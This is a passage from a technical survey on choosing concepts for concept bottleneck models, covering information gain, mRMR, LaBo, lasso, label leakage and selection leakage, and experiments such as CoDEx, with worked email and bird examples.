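The first term never rises as S grows, because knowing more concepts never makes C more uncertain on average. If the concepts are independent given the label, the second term is H(C|Y) whatever S contains, so the difference never rises either, which is what diminishing returns means. In the German example, the two bits are independent overall but not given the label. Once a reader knows that an email is fraudulent, its language reveals the account setting.

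Class-level annotation meets the condition automatically, because if every bird of a species has the same concept values, the label determines all of them and the second term is zero. I(Y; C_S) then equals H(C_S), and greedy selection favors concepts that split the species into many groups of similar size. The guarantee applies to the annotated values but not necessarily to a model's concept scores, which vary between photographs.

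When people annotate each input separately, the concepts are much less likely to be independent given the label. For example, fraudulent emails that ask for gift-card codes are probably more likely than other fraudulent emails to name a shop. *Algorithms for Approximate Minimization of the Difference Between Submodular Functions, with Applications* (2012) observes that selected features are usually not independent given the label, and *Information-theoretic Feature Selection* calls the assumption "very restrictive and unrealistic". Diminishing returns can still hold without this independence. Two copies of one concept are completely dependent given the label, but the second adds no information after the first.

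Diminishing returns can also fail in cases less contrived than an exclusive-or. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (Bingham, 2026) gives an example in which the target is the sum of two independent, normally distributed measurements and noise, all with the same variance. Each measurement alone gives 0.29 bits about the target, but the two together give 0.79, more than twice as much. Learning one measurement removes variation that was hiding the effect of the other.

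A weaker guarantee covers such cases. The submodularity ratio γ is the sum of what several features would each add alone, divided by what they add together, taking the lowest value over all the combinations that could arise. Greedy selection reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best score. In Bingham's example γ is about 0.74, which lowers the guarantee from 63% to 52%. For the exclusive-or γ is zero, so there is no guarantee. *Submodular meets Spectral* (2011), which introduced the ratio for a measure of statistical fit, argues that γ helps explain why greedy selection often works well even with strongly correlated features.

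*Greedy Modality Selection via Approximate Submodular Maximization* (2022) relaxes the condition differently, by letting features share up to ε of information given the label. The information a concept adds about the label can then increase by at most ε as the set grows.

Papers on concepts do not always mention the condition that concepts be independent given the label. Jeyakumar and colleagues write that I(Y; C_S) is submodular and use the 63% guarantee for the phrases they extract from people's explanations of video clips. Phrases in the same explanation can easily be correlated even among clips with the same label, so the guarantee does not follow without further argument, though the selected phrases may still be good ones. *One budget, many labels* (2026), which extends greedy selection to several labels at once, states its assumption that each label's information is submodular and gives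 conditional independence as a case where this holds.

### Subtracting redundancy

Peng, Long and Ding (2005), in *Feature selection based on mutual information*, developed minimum redundancy and maximum relevance (mRMR) because joint information is hard to estimate directly. It needs only one pair of variables at a time. At each step it adds the candidate C with the highest value of

I(C;Y) − (1/|S|) Σ_{C′ in S} I(C;C′).

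The first term is relevance, which is the candidate's information gain. The second is redundancy, the average information that the candidate shares with the concepts already chosen. Redundancy doesn't apply to the first choice, so the concept with the highest gain is chosen first. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* gives the example of a robin's "red breast" and "red chest". Once "red breast" is chosen, mRMR skips "red chest" in favor of something like beak shape.

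The table shows how the rules score four candidates for the second concept, after "time pressure". All 200 emails that threaten to close the reader's account also apply time pressure, and 140 of them are fraudulent. The last candidate occurs in one fraudulent email, which does not apply time pressure.

| Candidate | Information gain (bits) | Added to time pressure (bits) | mRMR score |
|---|---|---|---|
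| Urges the reader to act quickly | 0.044 | 0 | −0.927 |
| Asks for gift-card codes | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Threatens to close the account | 0.030 | 0.003 | −0.292 |
| Occurs in one email | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

Top-M selection picks the duplicate, while greedy selection and mRMR both pick gift-card codes. Greedy selection and mRMR give gift-card codes the same score because gift-card codes and the first concept chosen are independent given the label. Under that condition, the mRMR score of the second concept equals the information it adds.

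They rank the account threats differently. mRMR subtracts everything that a candidate shares with time pressure, including information that has nothing to do with fraud. Emails that threaten to close the account nearly always apply time pressure, so the penalty is ten times the relevance. The concept that occurs in a single email ranks higher, even though it adds less information and could easily be an accident of sampling. In a sparse pool with thousands of such concepts, mRMR can fill the list with them unless the builder first applies a frequency cut-off or a shuffling test.

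The method also misses the exclusive-or, more completely than greedy selection does. The email's language and the account setting have no relevance and no redundancy, so each scores zero even after the other is in the list.

### Discriminability and coverage

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduced LaBo, which builds a bottleneck for images from sentences written by the language model GPT-3. LaBo collects 500 sentences about each class, splits them into shorter concepts, removes class names, and selects k concepts per class. It scores concepts with CLIP, a model that measures how well a phrase matches a picture by turning both into comparable lists of numbers.

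For each concept c, LaBo averages the match over the training images of each class y, then divides by the total over all classes. This gives shares s(y|c) that add up to 1. The concept's discriminability is their negative entropy,

D(c) = Σ_y s(y|c) log s(y|c),

which is highest when the concept matches images of only one class. Discriminability resembles information gain, but it leaves out how common the concept is. With yes-or-no values in place of CLIP's matches, and logarithms to base 2, gift-card codes would have a discriminability of −0.29 and time pressure −0.93. Gift-card codes would therefore rank first. The formula also does not check which class the concept matches. A phrase that GPT-3 wrote about sparrows can score well because CLIP finds it in pictures of eagles.

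LaBo adds a second term for coverage, which sums each candidate concept's similarity in meaning to the closest selected concept, over all candidates for the class. The score for a set is a weighted sum of total discriminability and coverage. This score is submodular by construction, so the 63% guarantee holds without assuming independence. However, the guarantee applies to this score, not to information about the label.

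Once one of two identical concepts is in the set, the other adds no coverage but still adds its full discriminability, so both are selected if discriminability has enough weight. Coverage is also flawed, because it rewards a selection for resembling the candidate pool even if much of the pool is useless for recognising images.

Yang and colleagues compared selection methods on 11 image datasets. With one labelled image per class, selecting by the full score gave an average accuracy of 63.0%, compared with 61.0% for discriminability alone, 59.7% for coverage alone and 59.2% for random choice from each class's candidates. Taking the concepts that best matched images of the class, regardless of other classes, did worse than random choice, at 54.6%. With all the training images, every method scored between 84.9% and 85.7%, so the choice of concepts made little difference when labels were plentiful,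 at least with 50 concepts per class.

Selecting concepts by LaBo's score rather than at random made more difference to how well CLIP's matches fitted the concepts' meanings. Yang and colleagues showed people the ten images that CLIP matched most strongly to a concept and asked which ones the concept described. People chose 14% of the images for concepts selected by LaBo's score and 23% for randomly selected ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that their score favours more specific concepts, which are harder for CLIP to recognise.

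Discriminability is also unreliable when calculated from few labels. In *Concept Bottleneck with Visual Concept Filtering for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) added a third term, which needs no labels and measures how much a concept's CLIP match varies from image to image. The match varies little for phrases like "may not become apparent for years", because they describe nothing visible. On photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, the new term raised accuracy from 36.5% to 53.2% with one labelled image per class, but only from 80.8% to 81.0% with the full dataset. The results with few labels look noisy, since LaBo did worse with eight images per class than with two.

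### Lasso weights

Another approach is to train a simple classifier on all the candidates and keep those it relies on most. Lasso does this with a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, use it to choose concepts for a tree of small bottlenecks. They fit a logistic regression that minimises

prediction loss + λ Σ_l Σ_j |W_lj|,

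where W_lj is the weight of concept j for class l and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A concept's importance is the sum of its absolute weights over all classes, and they keep the concepts with the highest sums.

Because lasso fits all the weights together, a concept that adds little to the others usually gets a small weight. But lasso can mishandle identical concepts. If two copies of time pressure should have a total weight of 1, the penalty is the same whether one copy gets all of it or each gets 0.5. An even split halves the importance of both, so neither might be selected, although either would have been on its own. Lasso also fails on the exclusive-or, because no weighted sum of the two bits separates the classes, and it sets both weights to zero.

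Lasso also depends on the scale of a concept's scores. If a builder divides the scores by ten, the concept's weight has to be ten times larger to have the same effect, which makes its penalty ten times larger too. Builders who use lasso therefore usually put all concepts on a common scale first. Information gain does not change when a concept's values are rescaled.

### Setting M

M can be set by how many concepts a person can be expected to read. Barker and colleagues argue that people can reason about only a few concepts at once, so they group the 112 yes-or-no bird attributes into 28 questions such as "wing colour". Six of these questions were enough for their model to reach its best accuracy.

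Even a small number of concepts per class can add up to a long list. LaBo's default of 50 concepts per class gives 10,000 concepts for 200 bird species. Wang and Paschke instead set a separate limit for each decision in their tree, based on the number of branches and the average share of concepts per decision.

A builder can also set a target for information and use it to determine M. Jeyakumar and colleagues add phrases until the set has a chosen share of the information that all the candidates have together. That total is hard to estimate, because the problem of rare combinations is worst when every candidate is included. The method can also stop at M = 1, because one concept that restates the label perfectly reaches any target by itself.

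*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) puts limits on three losses, for discriminability, coverage and diversity, and looks for the smallest sets of concepts that stay within those limits on separate calibration data. It chooses one set for each training input and combines these sets into the final vocabulary, which can therefore be much larger than any one of them.

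The third option is to increase M until accuracy on validation data stops improving. For LaBo, increasing the number of concepts per class from one to ten raised accuracy from 79.0% to 84.7% with all the training images, and increasing it from ten to 50 added only one point. With one labelled image per class, the increase from ten to 50 added five points. In *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, accuracy on the birds levelled off at around 32 of 112 concepts.

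*ReCBM* (2026) sets a stricter test by requiring a shorter list to match the full model on validation data in both class accuracy and the F1 score of its concept predictions. The model can infer missing concepts from those it keeps, so a short list may depend on relationships between concepts that a reader does not see. Stammer and colleagues train their classifier to work with any number of concepts from the top of the list, so a user can choose M later.

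M also affects how much the selection rule matters. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares choosing concepts by their average activation with choosing them at random. On the bird photographs, ranking by activation was 28 percentage points more accurate with 50 concepts and 24 points with 100. With larger vocabularies, random choice did as well or slightly better. A comparison at a large M can therefore make very different selection rules look equally good.

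### Keeping test labels out of the selection

Every rule in this section except random choice and ranking by activation uses class labels, and applying a rule that uses labels before setting aside test examples causes evaluation leakage. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) measured how much this can distort results in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*. They reanalysed two cancer datasets for which other researchers had reported almost perfect classification from two or three genes. One had 62 colon tissue samples with measurements of 2,000 genes, and the other had 72 leukaemia samples with 7,129 genes.

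Researchers usually test a classifier on so few samples by cross-validation. They leave out one sample or one group of samples, train on the rest, predict the class of what was left out, and repeat this until every sample has been left out. The earlier studies had chosen their genes using all the samples before testing the classifier, so each left-out sample had already helped to choose the genes.

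Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the analysis but selected the genes inside the cross-validation, without the left-out samples. With greedy forward selection on the colon data, the uncorrected error was 6.5% for three genes, and the corrected error was about 15% for more than seven. On the leukaemia data, the uncorrected error was zero for three genes, and the corrected error was about 5%. They had first used all the samples to cut each dataset to 400 genes, so even the corrected errors may be slightly too low.

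They then shuffled the labels of the colon samples, so that no gene had any real connection to the class, and selected genes by repeatedly dropping those with the smallest weights in a classifier. Averaged over 20 shuffles, the uncorrected error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with only eight. With selection inside the cross-validation, the error was between 40% and 45%, about what guessing would produce.

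Concept selection can also involve far more candidates than examples. With one labelled photograph for each of 200 bird species, LaBo has 200 examples and at least 100,000 GPT-3 sentences to choose from. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating discriminability on training images, tuning the score's weights on a development set, and reporting accuracy on separate test images.

The same separation must apply to every choice that uses labels, including M and any bin boundaries. If a builder tries ten values of M and reports the best validation accuracy, that figure is likely to be too high, and the builder can correct it only by measuring accuracy on a fresh test set.

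A further complication for a model that people are meant to read is that each round of cross-validation selects its own list. Ambroise and McLachlan warn that these lists may have only a few genes in common with the one selected from all the data. The corrected error therefore measures how well the selection procedure works rather than any one list. A builder who wants to know how well the final list of concepts predicts the class needs test examples that had no part in choosing it.

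## What can be proved about information gain and label leakage

Ranking concepts by information gain assumes that a concept with more information about the label is more useful for predicting it. A theorem from 1970 supports this assumption, but it applies equally to a concept that restates the label. A few short proofs show when such a concept ranks first and why the scores alone are not enough to identify it.

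### The case for informative concepts

Hellman and Raviv proved that the best possible classifier that sees only the concept C has an error rate of at most H(Y|C)/2, with entropy in bits. Kom Samo (2021) states the same bound in *LeanML* as an accuracy of at least 1 − H(Y|C)/2.

To see why, for any one value of the concept, let p be the probability of the most likely class. The best guess is wrong with probability 1 − p. If p is at least one half, the entropy of the classes is at least that of a coin with probabilities p and 1 − p, which is at least 2(1 − p). If p is below one half, the entropy is at least log₂(1/p), which is also at least 2(1 − p). In both cases the error is at most half the entropy, and averaging over the concept's values gives the bound.

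In the example of 1,000 emails, the model's scores for "phishing attempt" leave 0.31 bits of uncertainty about the label, so the best classifier that uses them is wrong at most 15.5% of the time. Its actual error is 6%, because the model detects the concept in 10 legitimate emails and misses it in 50 fraudulent ones. Fano's inequality implies that no classifier that uses these scores can have an error below about 5.6%.

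According to Kom Samo, the best error can fall at either limit or anywhere in between, and with two classes the limits can be 16 percentage points apart. A concept with less information can therefore give better predictions, as *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search to Calculate Mutual Information in High Dimensions* (2023) points out. For example, a concept that occurs in 200 of the 500 fraudulent emails and no legitimate ones has a gain of 0.24 bits, and the best classifier that uses it is wrong 30% of the time. A concept that occurs in 360 fraudulent emails and 140 legitimate ones has a gain of only 0.14 bits, but the error is 28%. Strictly, minimising conditional entropy minimises the upper limit on the error, although *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (2018) concludes from the bounds that it is equivalent to minimising the error itself.

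*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* uses the Hellman-Raviv bound to argue that a model should put as much information about the label as possible into its first few concepts. The argument works in bits, but the paper states the bound in nats, which use natural logarithms, and in those units it is false. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the bound would imply that someone could guess the coin with an error of at most half that, or 35%, when the lowest possible error is 50%.

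The bound is also weak when there are many classes. With 200 equally common bird species, H(Y) is 7.64 bits, and the bound guarantees nothing until the concepts reduce the uncertainty to less than 2 bits. That takes at least six yes-or-no concepts, so the bound cannot justify choosing any single concept on its own.

### The ceiling on information gain

Information gain cannot exceed H(Y), the entropy of the label, and a renamed copy of the label reaches this maximum. The Hellman-Raviv bound, which justifies choosing informative concepts, then gives its strongest guarantee, a Bayes error of zero, even though the copy explains nothing.

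This appears to have happened in a published ranking. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* includes a task in which the model predicts whether annotators marked a celebrity's face as "attractive". The paper describes the other facial attributes as the concepts, but "attractive" itself comes first in its list of 40, with 0.6928 nats of information about the label. The maximum for a yes-or-no concept is 0.6931. The next most informative concept, heavy makeup, has 0.12.

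The paper also reports that accuracy on this task became nearly perfect after a simulated user corrected three concepts, and it describes the other 37 as effectively redundant. If "attractive" was one of the concepts in that experiment, the first correction gave the model the label it was supposed to predict.

A copy of the label also makes the rest of the ranking unreliable, because no other concept can add information about the label once greedy selection has chosen the copy. With mRMR, the relevance and redundancy of each candidate for second place both equal the information it shares with the label, so they cancel and every candidate scores exactly zero. The published ranking put "five o'clock shadow" second with a score of 0.0000, although its relevance was one sixtieth that of "heavy makeup".

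### The number of classes and the choice of score

A restatement of one class is less of a problem for an overall ranking when there are many classes. With K equally common classes, a yes-or-no concept true of exactly one class has a gain of

−(1/K) log₂(1/K) − (1 − 1/K) log₂(1 − 1/K).

If all classes are equally common, a concept that is present in every example of one class and absent from all others has an information gain of 1 bit for two classes, 0.47 bits for ten and 0.045 bits for 200. A concept shared by exactly half of the classes has a gain of 1 bit in all three cases.

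The attribute keeps its advantage even if the annotations are poor. If annotators record it wrongly at random in a share e of the photographs, its gain is 1 bit minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. With ten classes, it still ranks above a perfectly recorded class name as long as e is below 12%, and with 200 classes, e can be as high as 37%.

Other scores give different results. The table compares the name of one species with an attribute that the species shares with 99 others, assuming perfect annotation.

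| Score | Species name | Attribute shared by 100 species |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain over all 200 species | 0.045 bits | 1 bit |
| Information gain for that species against the rest | 0.045 bits | 0.005 bits |
| Gain ratio | 1 | 1 |
| LaBo's discriminability (logarithms to base 2) | 0 | −6.64 |

The species name has the highest possible score against the rest, and its discriminability is zero, which is also the highest possible value. This is one reason LaBo has to remove class names from its phrases before scoring them. The gain ratio cannot distinguish between the two concepts.

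An overall ranking can select several concepts that together restate the label, even when there are many classes. For example, if 200 species are numbered from 0 to 199 in binary, the digits give eight yes-or-no concepts, such as "the third digit is 1", each with a gain of between 0.94 and 1 bit. Together they identify the species, although none of them describes a bird. A real pool of concepts is unlikely to contain binary digits, but a language model given a list of species names could easily suggest "is a warbler", which restates the label for a whole group of species.

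### Class-level annotation removes the label from the ranking

Information gain is symmetric, so it is also the drop in uncertainty about the concept once the label is known:

I(C;Y) = H(C) − H(C|Y).

With class-level annotation, the label determines the concept's value, so H(C|Y) = 0 and

I(C;Y) = H(C).

For a yes-or-no concept, H(C) depends only on the share of examples that have it, and is highest when that share is one half. The ranking therefore sorts concepts by how evenly they divide the examples. A builder could produce the same ranking without the classes, by counting how many examples have each concept. In the *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* ranking for birds, the first concept has a relevance of 0.6931 nats, or 1 bit, as expected for an attribute that half the birds have.

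A meaningless concept can have an information gain just as high. If a builder tosses a coin once for each of the 200 species and assigns the result to every bird of that species, the concept will typically have a gain of more than 0.99 bits. Shuffling the labels between photographs would not reveal that the concept is meaningless, because the coin tosses do predict the species in this dataset.

Taking a majority vote within each class can also exaggerate weak evidence. Suppose half the species have their wings spread in 60% of their photographs, and the other half in 40%. If annotators label each photograph separately, "wings spread" has a gain of 0.029 bits. After a majority vote within each species, the gain is 1 bit, even though spread wings in a single photograph are no better evidence of the species than before.

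### Ranking by predicted scores

Many builders have no human annotations and calculate information gain from a model's concept scores instead. The gain of a score Ĉ differs from that of the true concept C in two ways:

I(Ĉ;Y) = I(C;Y) + I(Ĉ;Y|C) − I(C;Y|Ĉ).

The second term on the right is the information the score gives about the label to someone who already knows the true value of the concept. The third is the information about the label that the true value would add to the score, which the model has lost through its mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga defines concept-score leakage as the second term minus the third. This measure can therefore be zero even when the score contains extra information about the label, if the model's mistakes lose the same amount.

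Suppose half of the fraudulent emails and half of the legitimate ones open with a greeting, so the concept has no information gain. A model scores emails with a greeting 0.9 if fraudulent and 0.8 if legitimate, and emails without one 0.2 if fraudulent and 0.1 if legitimate. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model detects greetings perfectly. But its exact scores also identify the class of every email, so their information gain is 1 bit, the same as the label's and the highest possible.

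Rounding the scores to yes or no would bring the gain back to zero here. It would not help if the model made different mistakes in the two classes, for example by detecting nonexistent greetings only in fraudulent emails.

Leakage cannot add more label information than H(Y|C), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concept is known. In a ranking based on scores, leakage can therefore add the most information to the least informative concepts.

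Leakage also undermines the guarantee in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* that the upper bound on the error never rises as a person corrects more concepts. The argument for it is that each correction adds information about the label. But a correction replaces the score with the true value, which removes any label information leaked into the score. In the greeting example, a correction reduces the information about the label from 1 bit to zero. The bound includes a separate penalty for leakage, but it can rise if that penalty grows.

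### Why the statistics cannot identify meaning

In a hypothetical set of 500 hawk photographs and 500 duck photographs, a hooked beak is visible in 450 of the hawk photographs and ten of the duck photographs. One photographer's watermark appears in the same number of photographs in each class. These counts match those for "phishing attempt" in the emails, so all three concepts have an information gain of 0.690 bits. The beak is evidence for the class, the watermark is an artefact, and "phishing attempt" restates the class.

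Any other score calculated from the counts, such as the gain ratio, chi-squared, bi-normal separation or the shuffling test, must also give all three the same value, because its inputs are the same. Collecting more photographs from the same sources does not help distinguish them either, since it only gives more precise estimates of the same proportions.

Comparing concepts with each other adds information about their redundancy but not their meaning. Swapping the names of two concepts throughout the dataset would leave every calculated number the same.

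Something like this seems to have happened in the bird ranking in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*. The sixth-ranked concept is "spatulate", or spoon-shaped, bills, with a relevance of 0.676 nats. A concept's information gain can't exceed its own entropy, so between 41% and 59% of the photographs must be labelled with this attribute, but very few birds have spoon-shaped bills. The names are probably off by one place in the dataset's list of attributes, where "all-purpose" bills come next. The error doesn't affect the calculation, and only a reader who knows something about birds could notice it.

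Telling evidence from an artefact requires information from outside the table. One source is a second dataset in which the artefact no longer predicts the class, such as the bird photographs whose backgrounds Koh and colleagues reshuffled. If the hawk photographs come from someone else, the watermark no longer predicts the class, but the beak still does. This test cannot expose a concept that restates the label, because "is a hawk" predicts hawks in every dataset. To find such a concept, someone has to read its name and ask whether a person could check it without first deciding the class.

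The scores can still be used to choose which concept names to read first. A single piece of real evidence rarely settles a difficult question, so a concept whose information gain is close to the maximum deserves a closer look, especially if it is far ahead of the rest. In the celebrity ranking, "attractive" had nearly six times the information gain of the next concept. This check works less well when the model often scores a restatement of the label wrongly, or in a task with 200 classes, where even the name of a class has a low gain.

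### When the choice of concepts reveals the class

The results so far concern the information in a concept's values. If a model selects different concepts for each input, which concepts it selects can also reveal the class.

Oosterhuis and colleagues define this precisely. Let S be the concepts that a selector chooses for one input, and c_S their values. The selector has no selection leakage if, for every possible selection,

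p(y | c_S) = p(y | c_S, the selector chose S).

In other words, someone who knows the values of the chosen concepts learns nothing more about the label from the fact that the selector chose them.

Their example has two features, treated here as concepts A and B. Each is present in half of the inputs, independently of the other, and the class is the number of concepts present. Without leakage, predicting the class perfectly requires both values. The selector in the table shows at most one value.

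| Concept A | Concept B | What the selector shows | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | A is present | 2 |
| Absent | Present | B is present | 1 |
| Present | Absent | B is absent | 1 |
| Absent | Absent | Nothing | 0 |

Knowing only that A is present leaves classes 1 and 2 equally likely. But this selector reveals A only when B is also present, so a classifier that has learned this pattern predicts class 2. It also predicts class 0 when the selector reveals nothing. The classifier is always right, although the selector hides five of every eight values. A person who read "A is present" as the explanation would not see why the classifier had ruled out class 1.

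A fixed list of M concepts satisfies the definition because it is the same for every new input. The training labels helped determine the list, so the risk on the training examples is evaluation leakage.

Selectors can learn such codes without anyone intending it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies methods that train a selector and a classifier together, with a penalty for each feature the selector keeps. It proves that if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best strategy under this training keeps no more than one feature per input. The position of that feature then encodes the class, as in the digit classifier that used the L2X method to keep a single pixel and was right 96% of the time.

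Concept lists are also long enough for a selector to encode the label in its choice of concepts. With 112 concepts, a selector that shows at most one has 113 possible messages, too few to give each of 200 species its own. If it can show up to two, it has 6,329, which is more than enough.

A selector can also omit a feature that it relies on. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. A blood test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, determines whether a heart scan or a chest x-ray is more informative for these patients. The selector can use the troponin result to choose which scan to show without showing the result itself.

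To test existing methods, Oosterhuis and colleagues built a task with ten yes-or-no features and calculated the best accuracy any selector could achieve without leakage. L2X and three other methods exceeded this limit, which proves that they leak. One of the three was REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues had designed to prevent leakage.

Oosterhuis and colleagues propose choosing features one at a time, using only the values already shown. The first choice must be the same for every input, or drawn from the same distribution, because the selector has not yet seen any values. They prove that this procedure cannot leak. On images of clothing, it did better with six small patches per image than a fixed selection did with ten, so choosing separately for each input can help even without leakage.

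Using an input's own label to choose its explanation is riskier. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that features chosen with the true label can appear to predict it better than all the features together. They describe a patient with a 55% chance of returning to hospital, whose notes say that the patient "denies chest pain". An explanation that omits the word "denies" could make the chance look like 80%.

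They also prove that choosing features without using the true label cannot produce this excess on average. But an explanation built around the model's predicted class can make that class look too likely for a particular input. This matters for bottlenecks with a separate concept list for each class, because a user shown only the predicted class's list may never see the evidence against that class.

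Tests for selections that encode the label can miss concepts that are merely tied to it. Jethani and colleagues' 2021 paper introduced EVAL-X, which trains a separate classifier on inputs with random features hidden, so that it can't learn the selector's code, then checks how well it predicts from the selected features. But *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that explanations of movie-review classifications passed this test when their words were chosen using statistics linking words to the predicted label. Such words need no code because they predict the label for any classifier. With ten words per review, the test classifier was right 83.7% of the time.

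### Does the case for leakage cover label proxies?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues in a position paper that researchers should control concept-score leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Without any leakage, a model with an incomplete concept list loses accuracy.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. They assume that each concept's representation has a part that encodes the concept and a residual part, with R standing for all the residuals together. The first condition, sufficiency, is

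I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C),

which means that the residuals contain nearly all the label information in the input X that the concepts lack. The second, localisation, is that the concept part of each representation adds about as much information about the label as the concept's true value would. A person can then correct that part and expect the prediction to respond appropriately.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for wrong predictions made after every concept has been set to its true value. With an ideal classifier, the lowest possible value of this penalty is

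H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

The first term on the right does not depend on the model, so training can reduce the penalty only by increasing the label information in the residuals. This proves that the method promotes sufficiency. It also promotes localisation, and Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises, without proof, that this is because networks tend to learn the simplest solution available.

The experiments used 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A model with those concepts and 500 additional unnamed units identified 73% of the birds, compared with 48% for a model restricted to the concepts. The two models detected the concepts about equally well and relied on similar ones. Of the five units with the largest weights for each species, an average of 4.3 were the same in both models, about as many as when the restricted model was trained twice. Without the new penalty, the average was 2.0.

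These results are good evidence that leakage need not stop a model from using its concepts or responding to corrections. They are weaker evidence about whether a person can understand the model. The extra 25 percentage points came from unnamed units, and a user who reads the 22 concept scores cannot see what those units contributed. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but argues that those from a less accurate model with the same 22 concepts would be no more complete.

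The argument does not extend to label-proxy concepts. The true value of "phishing attempt" is the label itself, even though the model in the email example sometimes scored it wrongly. No score can contain more information about the label than the label itself, so there is no concept-score leakage to defend. The true value also makes the list complete, because once the label is known, nothing else in the email can add information about it.

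A concept like this even satisfies both conditions for benign leakage. Sufficiency holds without the residuals because no information is missing for them to supply. Localisation holds even if the model ignores all the other concepts, because their true values add nothing once the list contains the label. Correcting a wrong score for "phishing attempt" would give the model the right class, so the model would seem to respond very well to human help, but the person would have to classify the email to make the correction.

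If anything, the position paper gives a reason to leave label proxies out. A builder who loses accuracy by removing the concept "phishing attempt" can recover some of it with unnamed units, and users will at least know that part of the prediction has no explanation.

Artefacts are harder to deal with in this way. Espinosa Zarlenga considers concerns about shortcuts legitimate but sets them aside as a general problem of neural networks. Yet sufficiency requires the residuals to keep all the label information that the concepts lack, which in the hawk photographs includes the watermark. Removing "watermark" from the concept list would therefore not stop the model from using the watermark, and would make its influence harder for a user to see.

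## Experiments with selection by mutual information

Three published systems that choose or order concepts by mutual information have been tested on real data. CoDEx (2022) extracts concepts from people's explanations of videos, SCOM (2023) chooses a new set of concepts for every input, and the Matryoshka model (2026) puts all its concepts in one fixed order. Each keeps nearly all of its accuracy with a fraction of its concepts on at least one dataset. It is harder to tell whether those concepts describe evidence for the class, mainly because of where the concept values come from.

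### CoDEx: concepts from explanations

Jeyakumar and colleagues built CoDEx for classifying videos, where a ready-made list of concepts rarely exists. Their first dataset has 2,000 baseball clips, each 12 seconds long, with the labels "strike", "ball", "foul", "out" and "in play". They screened over 450 online workers for knowledge of baseball, and the 150 who qualified wrote the explanations. The second dataset has 2,020 clips of everyday life in ten categories, such as cooking, news and animals. About 200 workers supplied the labels and explanations.

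The baseball explanations contained 1,885 different phrases. Grouping them and dropping groups that occurred fewer than three times left 225 concepts. Greedy selection then needed 78 of these to reach 90% of the information the whole pool had about the label. For the everyday clips, the same steps reduced 1,678 phrases to 104 concepts and then to 62. The researchers chose 90% because keeping more concepts did not improve accuracy.

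The labels had already influenced the grouping. CoDEx treats two phrases as less alike if they tend to occur with different labels. This separates "the ball passed inside the strike zone" from "the ball passed outside the strike zone", which are similar as text but opposite in meaning. However, it can also separate two wordings of the same fact if people use one for fouls and the other for outs. Each wording would then carry more information about the label than the fact itself does.

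A network then learned to predict from each video which concepts its explanation contained, and to predict the class from those concepts. The table shows the results of leaving out parts of CoDEx. Concept AUC is the chance that the network scores a video with a given concept higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Concept list | Baseball accuracy | Baseball concept AUC | Everyday accuracy | Everyday concept AUC |
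|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CoDEx | 68.38% | 0.880 | 61.68% | 0.860 |
| Without selection by information | 68.36% | 0.772 | 61.68% | 0.713 |
| Without grouping | 67.80% | 0.732 | 59.31% | 0.689 |
| Without either | 65.29% | 0.702 | 54.70% | 0.647 |
| Single words instead of phrases | 63.47% | 0.729 | 58.02% | 0.743 |

Cutting 225 baseball concepts to 78 did not change the accuracy, which was about the same as that of an ordinary video network with no bottleneck (68.42%). Concept AUC rose, but the two AUC figures cover different lists of concepts, so the network may not have become better at detecting any of them. If the AUC is a plain average over concepts, and the 78 selected concepts already averaged 0.880 in the model that used all 225, then the other 147 averaged about 0.71, and dropping them would be enough to raise the average to 0.880.

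For the everyday clips, the same assumption implies that the 42 dropped concepts averaged 0.50. Either the network could not detect them at all, or including them made it worse at detecting the others. Either would be a good reason to drop them.

Concepts with more information about the label may also be easier to detect because the network learned the concepts and the classes together, and it can score a concept that closely follows the label just by recognising the class. We would therefore expect a high AUC from a label-proxy concept as well as from one with good visual evidence.

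The experiment shows that CoDEx could discard most of its concepts without losing accuracy. Because it did not compare the 78 selected concepts with 78 chosen at random or with the 78 most common, it does not show that mutual information selects concepts better than a simpler method.

### Evidence or justification

Jeyakumar and colleagues also trained a classifier on the concepts found in each clip's written explanation, without the video. Its accuracy was 75.68% on the baseball clips and 65.23% on the everyday clips, about seven and four percentage points higher than that of the video models. They conclude that the concepts are meaningful for the task, and that the video model would improve if it predicted them better.

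That may be right, but each explanation is someone's justification of a clip's correct label, so the text given to the classifier may contain the label itself.

A small example in the paper shows how this could happen. One explanation describes a ball that went into the stands and landed in foul territory. CoDEx keeps "it landed in foul territory" and drops "the ball into the stands". Among the four explanations in the example, both phrases occur only in this one, so they have the same information gain, and mutual information gives no reason to prefer the one that contains the name of the class. (The example is only an illustration. It keeps six of seven concepts, although three would be enough to identify all four labels.)

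Even so, "it landed in foul territory" is a reasonable concept. A viewer can see where the ball landed without first deciding whether the play was a foul. The same goes for whether a pitch passed outside the strike zone. These are the facts an umpire uses, and they predict the label well because the rules of baseball base the call on them.

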